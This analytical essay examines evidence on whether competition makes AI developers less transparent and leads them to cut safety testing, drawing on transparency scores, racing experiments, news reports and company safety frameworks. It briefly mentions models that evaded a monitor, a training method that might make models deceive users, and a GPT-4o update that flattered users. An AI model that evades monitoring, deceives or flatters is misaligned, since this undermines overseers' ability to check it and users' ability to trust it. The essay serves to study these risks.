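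Revenue from AI products helps science only if developers spend it on scientific research. An app that costs as much to run as it earns pays for no research, and competition can use up the profit from one that earns more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves AI, because the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Developers can reply that better AI will eventually be better at biology. That may be right, but it lets them put off the biology for another generation of models as long as a rival is close behind.

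In an August 2026 post quoted by The New World, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises". He added that talk of curing cancer had become a cliché that most people thought deceptive, and that the remedy was to actually cure it. He recorded the "relics of the past" video within three months.

Finally, the promised cures depend on a company still pursuing them once it is rich, including the unprofitable ones. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the law requires the company to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Trustees with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. These arrangements would allow, but do not require, Anthropic to spend its profits on unprofitable cures.

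Altman raised a different worry in an interview soon after Amodei's post. He complained that some people in AI offer the world cures and cheap goods in exchange for its "autonomy and impact over the future", and called this "a terrible sales pitch". The New World took him to mean Amodei and pointed out that Altman had made a similar promise. Altman's objection would apply even if every cure arrived on time, because patients could be healthy and still have no say in what the companies did next.

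## Evidence on whether competition reduces disclosure

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known attempt to measure disclosure by AI developers, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. (Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the ones behind chatbots.) The fall seems consistent with growing competition making developers more secretive, but it may have other causes. The researchers who run the Index changed both the companies and the questions between those years, and companies have different reasons for hiding different things.

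### How the Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about one leading model each. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company deals with misuse. A company earns a point for each satisfactory disclosure, even if the information is unflattering.

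The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports answering the questions, and seven did. They searched public documents themselves for six others that they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then dispute its score or supply more information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. The scores therefore partly reflect how much effort a company puts into responding.

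Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% (14 of 19) in 2024 to 30% in 2025. This drop may be the clearest sign that companies have lost interest in openness, because it doesn't depend on how the index words its questions. But none of the reasons the index lists for not submitting a report mentions rivals. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit a supplier to businesses, and a third that its team was too busy.

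### How far disclosure fell

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The average for these nine fell by only 6 points, from 55 to 49. The other 11 points of the overall fall came from changes in the companies the Index covered. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 22.

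Harder questions probably account for some of the remaining 6 points. The researchers wrote 55 new questions, adapted 36 from old ones and kept 9 unchanged. In 2024, for instance, a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could easily have lost points.

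Mistral's score also fell for reasons specific to the company. It wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and in 2024 companies had used these reports to publish new information on about 17 questions each. The researchers also switched from assessing Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, to assessing Mistral Medium 3, whose weights the company did not release. The switch reflects a real change in how Mistral treats its flagship model, but it isn't evidence that the company became more secretive about the same product.

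OpenAI and Meta submitted reports in both years, so missing reports can't explain why their scores fell. Some companies also stopped disclosing specific information. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but none of these in 2025. Disclosure probably did fall at Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The drops at Amazon, Anthropic and Google are small enough that the harder questions could fully explain them.

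The 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, came out that December, too early to reflect Meta's decision not to release the weights of Muse Spark.

### What companies choose to hide

Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' disclosure scores depend mainly on their own choices. IBM earned all 34 points available for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Copyright law and the AI race affect the whole industry, so if they determined how much companies disclose, the scores should be closer together.

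This is a good argument against the idea that competition forces companies to be secretive, but a weaker one against the idea that competition gives them something to lose by being open, because some companies have more to lose than others. IBM put the total cost of the small model it submitted at about $10 million. Google or OpenAI could learn little from how such a model was made, so IBM lost little by publishing the details. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, have more to protect, and their average score was 38. Wan and colleagues suspect that these five want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see no advantage in a high one. However, Midjourney and Mistral disclosed very little even though they, like IBM, were not at the frontier.

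Companies that sell mainly to businesses were much more open. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon averaged 68, compared with 29 for the other nine. These four also have competitors, but a bank that buys a model may need to tell its lawyers and regulators where the training data came from. Competition for such customers rewards disclosure, much as defenders of competition would expect.

The five developers of open-weight models averaged 50, compared with 35 for the eight closed developers. Most of this gap is due to IBM, and without it the open developers averaged 39. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models but scored only 32 and 26, partly because they disclosed little about their data or about risks. Companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, mostly on questions about how people use the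 models. This doesn't show that signing led them to disclose more, since companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign.

The kinds of information that companies withhold reveal more about their motives than their total scores do. The table shows the percentage of points that selected companies earned on each of four subjects.

| Company | How it acquired data | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards |
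|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 33% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed nothing about computing power but scored fairly well on risks and safeguards. The GPT-4 report followed the same pattern, which competition explains well. xAI was competing with both companies but scored zero on risks and safeguards. A rival could hardly use xAI's risk assessment to build a better model, so xAI must have had some other reason to withhold it, or not much of an assessment to publish. If it skipped the work because it was in a hurry, competition would have caused carelessness rather than secrecy.

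Wan and colleagues suggest that companies withhold different kinds of information for different reasons. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data, large investments give them a competitive reason to keep their computing power secret, and disclosing a model's risks could expose them to claims from people the model harms. These are informed guesses, since the scores show only whether a company disclosed something. A company may also leave something out without having anything to hide. No company, not even IBM, adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, so the difficulty of measuring the overlap may be part of the reason.

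### Start-ups that publish nothing

In July 2026 John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and his colleagues posted a bioRxiv preprint analyzing all 317 private AI start-ups valued at more than $1 billion between 1998 and 2025. Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* quotes at length from an article in the journal *Science* that describes the results. The researchers counted journal articles, conference papers and preprints whose first or last author worked at one of the companies, because those authors usually did or directed most of the work.

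More than half of the companies had never led a paper. Together they produced only about one in a thousand AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers that met the criteria.

The study shows that these companies contribute little to the scientific literature, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are secretive. It doesn't count blog posts, technical reports, code or model weights, so a start-up could release a model with full instructions for training it and still count as having published nothing. Many start-ups also build products on other companies' models and may have no discoveries to hide. The study covers private companies, so it excludes Google and Meta, which have published far more AI research than most start-ups.

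The explanations that outside researchers gave *Science* are more useful for understanding the effect of competition. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas compared AI with the drug industry, where patents protect discoveries after a company publishes them. AI companies have found that they gain little by disclosing their advances. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta said, "I don't think anybody's paying Google for that." Drug companies also compete fiercely, but patents allow them to disclose what is in their products. If the researchers are right, competition makes companies secretive mainly where patents don't work.

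The study also found that Chinese companies consistently published more than American ones. The Chinese companies face intense competition too, so this fits the view that trailing developers use openness to win users. It could equally reflect Chinese researchers' career incentives or the need to reassure foreign customers.

### DeepMind's publication rules

Google DeepMind offers better evidence about cause, because reporters learned why it changed its rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting of papers and its six-month embargo on "strategic" research. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The length of the embargo supports their account,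 because six months is long enough to give DeepMind a head start in using an idea but would do little to prevent a lawsuit or keep a dangerous technique from criminals.

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the vetting also made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products. Such papers help customers and safety researchers more than they help rivals build models. Google may still have wanted to suppress them for competitive reasons, since customers who read about a flaw can switch to another chatbot. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and that the new policy would preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

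A company can lose staff by being secretive, and this ought to limit how secretive it becomes. Researchers at Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where engineers work, think DeepMind's secrecy rules may have made it less attractive to scientists. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about 2 for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026.

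The publication rules probably explain little of that decline. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, and neither company publishes its most valuable methods. Current and former employees told Nolan about better pay elsewhere, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. When Sutskever wrote in 2016 that openness helped OpenAI recruit, a scientist who disliked secrecy could move to another leading laboratory that published freely. Now that all the leading companies guard their methods, a company is much less likely to lose scientists by doing the same.

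### Outside evaluators and trade secrets

Companies have usually defended secrecy about their methods while promising to be open about safety. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies. Amodei wanted evaluators to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Within days, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for the arrangement, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports.

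In private negotiations, however, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. To prevent this, the parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone inside one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

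This is the most direct evidence that competition can restrict disclosure of safety evidence as well as methods, because the people describing the talks named rivals as the reason. However, it comes from anonymous sources describing unfinished negotiations. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information.

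The companies' fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who learns how a model works could later take a job with a competitor. But someone with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, a company might find that a new training method makes its models better at programming and also more likely to deceive users. An evaluator could report the deception without naming the method, but other developers would then not know what to avoid. A company could also claim that a merely embarrassing finding is a trade secret, and readers of the edited report could not tell.

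The restriction on working at two laboratories would also have drawbacks. Few people can do this work, and someone who has seen inside two companies is best placed to notice if one is unusually careless.

### Withheld examples and dismissed researchers

In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. But examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

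The case does not show why Anthropic withheld the examples. Details of how a model evaded a monitor could help rivals, but they could also help attackers and would embarrass the company. Private disclosure partly worked, since METR saw the examples and was able to tell the public which conclusion they supported.

OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers is harder to interpret. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with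 METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Neither shows that competition was the motive. METR doesn't sell AI models, so OpenAI would have had a competitive reason to worry only if it thought the information might reach a competitor. But whatever the motive, the dismissals could reduce disclosure, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator have good reason to say less.

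Developers usually publish their safety tests when they launch a product, so tests of models they never release may go unpublished. One critic quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* asked whether the oversight that Hassabis has proposed would exempt a company that used a frontier model only internally, to develop still more powerful AI. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models in-house permanently, as some of their staff expect, customers will not be asking how those models did in testing. The companies might then disclose less even if competition did not change.

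### What scientists say about their own secrecy

Researchers can use surveys to ask people why they withheld something, instead of having to infer the reason from a company's documents. The best-known examples come from universities. In January 2002, Eric Campbell and colleagues published a survey of American geneticists in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Of those who had asked other academics for data or materials behind a published result, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Only 12% of geneticists admitted refusing anyone. Either a few people with popular data turned down many requests, or some geneticists had forgotten their refusals.

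Of the geneticists who admitted withholding data, 80% said that providing it took too much effort. Competitive reasons came next, with 64% protecting a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish and 53% protecting their own. Roughly Daily adds that 73% of the geneticists agreed that withholding data may help the individual researcher but harms the progress of science, which describes a collective action problem.

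Wei Hong and John Walsh compared surveys of scientists from 1966 and 1998 in *For Money or Glory?* (2009). They found that secrecy had grown, especially in experimental biology, and attributed the increase to a combination of commercial ties and scientific competition. So competition for credit alone may make scientists more secretive.

These surveys make it plausible that competition leads AI developers to withhold information, but academics who compete for credit must eventually publish. Fear of being beaten can therefore delay a geneticist's disclosure or even speed it up, whereas an AI company can profit by selling access to a model without ever explaining how it works. Competition also may not explain every case of withholding, since effort was the most common reason given, and the company that told Wan and colleagues it was too busy to write a report may have been telling the truth.

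### What disclosure laws have changed

A law that applies to all competitors should be especially effective against secrecy caused by racing. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American test of this idea. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, to report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. The leading companies were already publishing such frameworks, so the law may mainly make it harder for them to stop publishing them.

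SB 53 should matter more for companies that had disclosed little. In the 2025 Index, 7 of the 13 companies had published risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they would hold back a model or test it further. xAI was not among them. But the researchers finished collecting this data before SB 53 took effect, and nobody has published comparable scores since.

The law also has gaps. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer that builds an equally capable model with less computation may not have to report on it. Incident reports go to the state, which will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. The law also lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish.

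New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It was due to take effect in January 2027, so any influence it has had so far comes from companies preparing for it.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. The rules require a public summary of training data, the subject companies in the Index disclosed least about. However, most of the technical documentation that the code of practice calls for goes to regulators or to businesses that build on a model, so a company could follow the code fully and still score poorly on an index of public disclosure.

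Some evidence suggests that rules increase disclosure of the items they cover. All 13 companies in the Index disclosed which uses of their models they prohibit, and Wan and colleagues note that disclosure was generally highest where regulators expected it or where it was a standard part of launching a product. But a list of prohibited uses is easy to publish and helps a company shift the blame to customers who misbehave. A better test will be whether developers that had been silent about their training data publish useful summaries of it.

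### Data that could separate competition from other motives

The Index would be much better evidence if its researchers asked the same questions every year and searched for the answers themselves when a company didn't submit a report. They could then track how a company's disclosures change as its competitive position changes. If competition drives secrecy, a developer should disclose less about its methods as it approaches the frontier and more if it falls behind, while its disclosures about risk should change less. Meta and Mistral seem to have closed their flagship models as their ambitions grew, but two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

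How long a company keeps a secret would also help show whether competition is the reason for it. A training method loses most of its competitive value once rivals have something better, which can take less than a year, while the risk of a copyright lawsuit lasts much longer. A company that published the methods behind its outdated models but never described their training data would probably be worried about lawsuits as well as rivals. If it published neither, the reason might be habit, or a fear that the old methods still revealed something about the new ones.

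Regulators could compare what companies tell them in confidence with what those companies tell the public. A developer that fears only its rivals should be willing to tell a regulator nearly everything if the regulator can keep it secret, whereas one that fears liability or new rules would be reluctant to share information even in confidence.

The most direct evidence may already be in the companies' files. SB 53 requires developers that redact published safety documents to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the unredacted versions for five years. Someone with access to those versions could count how many of the passages removed as trade secrets would have helped a rival build a better model.

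## Evidence on whether competition shortens safety work

A developer can publish everything it knows about a model's risks and still know very little, because it tested the model for only a few days. To learn whether competition causes this, someone would have to compare how long a developer tests its models with and without a close rival, which nobody has managed to do. The available evidence is less direct. Experiments in which volunteers race for small sums of money record every choice, although the volunteers aren't running companies. A large study of scientists racing to publish measures real work, but in biology. News reports and company documents cover AI developers, but can't show what those developers would have done without rivals.

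### Volunteers in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned a player more in that round, whatever the other player chose. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6.

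The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

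The table shows how often the 338 players in the main analysis chose Unsafe from the second round on. The last two columns, calculated from the rules, give each player's average earnings if both players always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Earnings if both are always safe | Earnings if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
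| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall. They did so more than half the time even in the 90% group, where two players who always chose Unsafe would earn about a ninth as much as two who always chose Safe. Under the rules, an individual player could still gain by choosing Unsafe. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win the prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, raising average earnings from 59 units to about 99. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* undercut each other's safety for much the same reason.

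Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that players' general taste for gambling would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe more often in the 10% group, but the researchers added that group later. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the difference may partly reflect who was playing.

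The researchers then looked for other patterns. In the clearest one, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This fits the idea of a race to the bottom, but it doesn't prove that one choice caused the next, because the two players had been reacting to each other all along.

The finding in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead, so players who had fallen behind took more risk. Chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about 5% of the time, or 11% when the analysis left out players' first choices. In a simpler analysis that assumed being ahead had the same effect regardless of the previous round, the leaders were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

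Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how much carelessness competition adds. A better test would have some players develop the technology alone. The rules also spared the loser any setback, though a real catastrophe could harm the losers too. A player who expected to lose therefore had little reason to be careful.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and versions of it with up to five players. The models had no common strategy, and some could recite the rules but lost track of who was ahead. Their choices also changed when the researchers described the game differently, so the models are a poor guide to how companies would behave.

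### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) chose this field to test whether competition lowers quality, because its records are unusually good. Scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when they collected their data and when they deposited the structure. It also scores how sharp the data are and how well the structure fits them. These scores measure the quality of a team's work separately from how interesting the protein is.

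Hill and Stein studied 20,434 protein structures, each the first deposited for its protein. They measured competition indirectly, because teams keep their progress secret. They estimated how promising each protein had looked beforehand by predicting its citations from facts such as its type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Promising proteins attract more teams, and those at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th.

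Scientists finished the promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically take 1.8 years, and the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Hill and Stein found the same pattern in quality when they compared different projects by the same lead researcher, so careless scientists choosing the promising proteins can't be the whole explanation.

Promising proteins might be harder to solve, but adjusting for their size, which predicts difficulty well, reduced the effect on quality by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also compared these results with those of structural-genomics consortia, publicly funded teams that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and care less about being first. The quality of their work also fell as proteins became more promising, but by much less.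 After subtracting the consortia's pattern, Hill and Stein attributed to competition a speed-up of about four months and a fall in quality of 0.4 standard deviations, enough to take an average structure down to roughly the 34th percentile.

They also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several sciences, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. People who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that competition makes skilled professionals check less, though people don't always do what they say they would.

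The parallel with AI holds in some respects, since both fields have expert teams working in secret, a reward for being first, and checks that take time and are hard for outsiders to see. But the pressure on AI developers may well be stronger. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing a race made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish, whereas AI executives talk as if the winner could take most of the market.

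Other differences weaken the comparison. Biologists don't get sued over poor-quality protein structures, but AI companies have to worry about customers, courts and regulators. Later teams of biologists were also able to recover most of the lost quality, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. AI developers couldn't undo a catastrophe caused by their systems, though they can fix a chatbot that makes mistakes.

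The study also shows that faster work isn't necessarily careless. The structural-genomics teams took about seven months on average, versus 20 for everyone else, and their work was no worse. They saved time largely by not writing papers. The number of days a company spends on testing is therefore weak evidence of how careful it was, unless one also knows what its staff did in that time.

### OpenAI's shorter tests

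In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was putting fewer resources into reducing risks. A current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

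City AM contrasts the six months that OpenAI allowed for testing GPT-4 with less than a week for some later models. That probably exaggerates the change, because OpenAI spent those six months refining GPT-4 as well as testing it. But the testers were well placed to judge whether they had enough time, and eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind. The report is weaker evidence of motive, because staff don't necessarily know why their managers chose a deadline.

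The evidence that competition was the motive is better for GPT-4o. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google and that safety staff had worked 20-hour days. It also reported that, in an analysis completed after the launch, the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. A company trying to launch before a rival's conference cannot easily delay to investigate an odd result, so competition seems to have directly shortened the safety work in this case, though this is only one launch by one company.

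Companies have also released models without first publishing the documents that describe their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

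When a report is late, customers start using a model before anyone outside the company can check its tests. The testing itself may still have been done on time, since a company can finish its tests and write them up afterwards. SB 53 has since made late reports legally risky for large developers.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

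There is a sensible argument for relaxing safeguards when a rival's are weaker. If criminals can already get dangerous help from the rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm and still inconvenience honest users. But if several companies reason this way, one careless developer could lower the standard for all of them. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 80%. OpenAI could drop to 85% and still be more protective than the rival, and a third company could then do the same. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

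The clause is evidence that OpenAI expects competition to affect its safeguards, but not that it already has. OpenAI promised to announce any use of the clause publicly, so its use should be easy to spot. OpenAI has not replaced the framework since. In a later document on how it complies with Californian and European law, it describes the framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

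Anthropic went further in its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause if it fell short. However, the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones.

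On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this system. It now separates the precautions it will take whatever others do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet.

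Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its post announcing the change. It said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the planned precautions might be impossible for one company to achieve. The highest level of protection against theft, for example, would probably need help from national security agencies. But Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

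These statements are stronger evidence about motive than anonymous reports, because Anthropic sells itself on safety and had little to gain from admitting that rivals had influenced its safety policy. However, they concern a promise about future models, and Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it says it had introduced at reasonable cost. It also began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models, so in that respect the rewritten policy added safety work.

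Dropping the promise may still have done harm, because people had relied on it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had said so explicitly more than a dozen times. Anyone who heard them now has less reason to believe similar promises from Anthropic or its competitors.

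The new policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors, but they have the opposite effect to OpenAI's clause. The first two in the table apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
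| All its competitors near that level have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which *Racing to the Precipice* and similar models predict the most pressure to cut back on safety. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has promised nothing definite for that kind of race.

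### Whether shorter tests are worse tests

OpenAI's explanation for testing faster is that it can now improve a model without a long new round of training, so it releases models more often and has built automated tests to keep up. It supplements these with slower studies by experts, which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents partly as a check on whether the automated tests measure the right things. If automated tests can do the same work faster than people, shorter testing isn't necessarily worse.

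Automation could account for much of the lost time, but it doesn't explain why testers complained of having fewer resources. It also can't speed up every test. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low. The company therefore supported a long trial in a real laboratory. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer in this position can do all the testing it planned and still know little about its newest model. This problem results from rapid progress, and competition contributes to it only to the extent that it speeds up that progress.

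Anthropic has also found that testing too often can make tests worse. Its policy once required a full round every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, after finishing one round three days late and finding that the extra time had improved the results. Anthropic (2026) says the change was meant to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation is getting a model to show everything it can do). If three extra days made a noticeable difference, it is hard to defend giving testers less than a week with a model that might be dangerous.

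The July 2026 version of the policy goes further by letting a risk report describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to add recent changes at the last minute. Anthropic wants these reports to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with each new model. The 30-day allowance is a reasonable way to protect careful work from launch deadlines, but the more thorough report may then describe a model that the company has already improved.

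Defenders of quick releases also argue that the public finds faults that private testers miss, but OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o only partly supports them. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them and praised terrible ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, so a longer round of the same tests might not have helped. But private testing had already picked up the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway.

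Learning from public use works when users can see a fault and the developer can withdraw the model before it does much damage. Testing after release comes too late for the harms that OpenAI's framework tracks, which must be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

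## Whether knowing more about rivals slows a race or speeds it up

OpenAI and Anthropic both make some of their precautions depend on what rivals do, so it matters how much developers know about one another. The teams modeled in *Racing to the Precipice* could learn only how capable everyone was, and they were safest when they knew nothing. That seems to support secrecy about capabilities. A real developer might also learn how a rival builds its models, whether the rival has stopped, or what dangers it has found, and each kind of news affects a race differently.

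### How capable a rival is

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the earlier model. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Capability, safety and enmity work as before, but the state with the higher score (its capability minus its safety) no longer wins for certain. The "decisiveness" of the race determines how much a small lead improves a state's odds. A tiny lead almost guarantees victory when decisiveness is high, while a weak state can win by luck when it is low.

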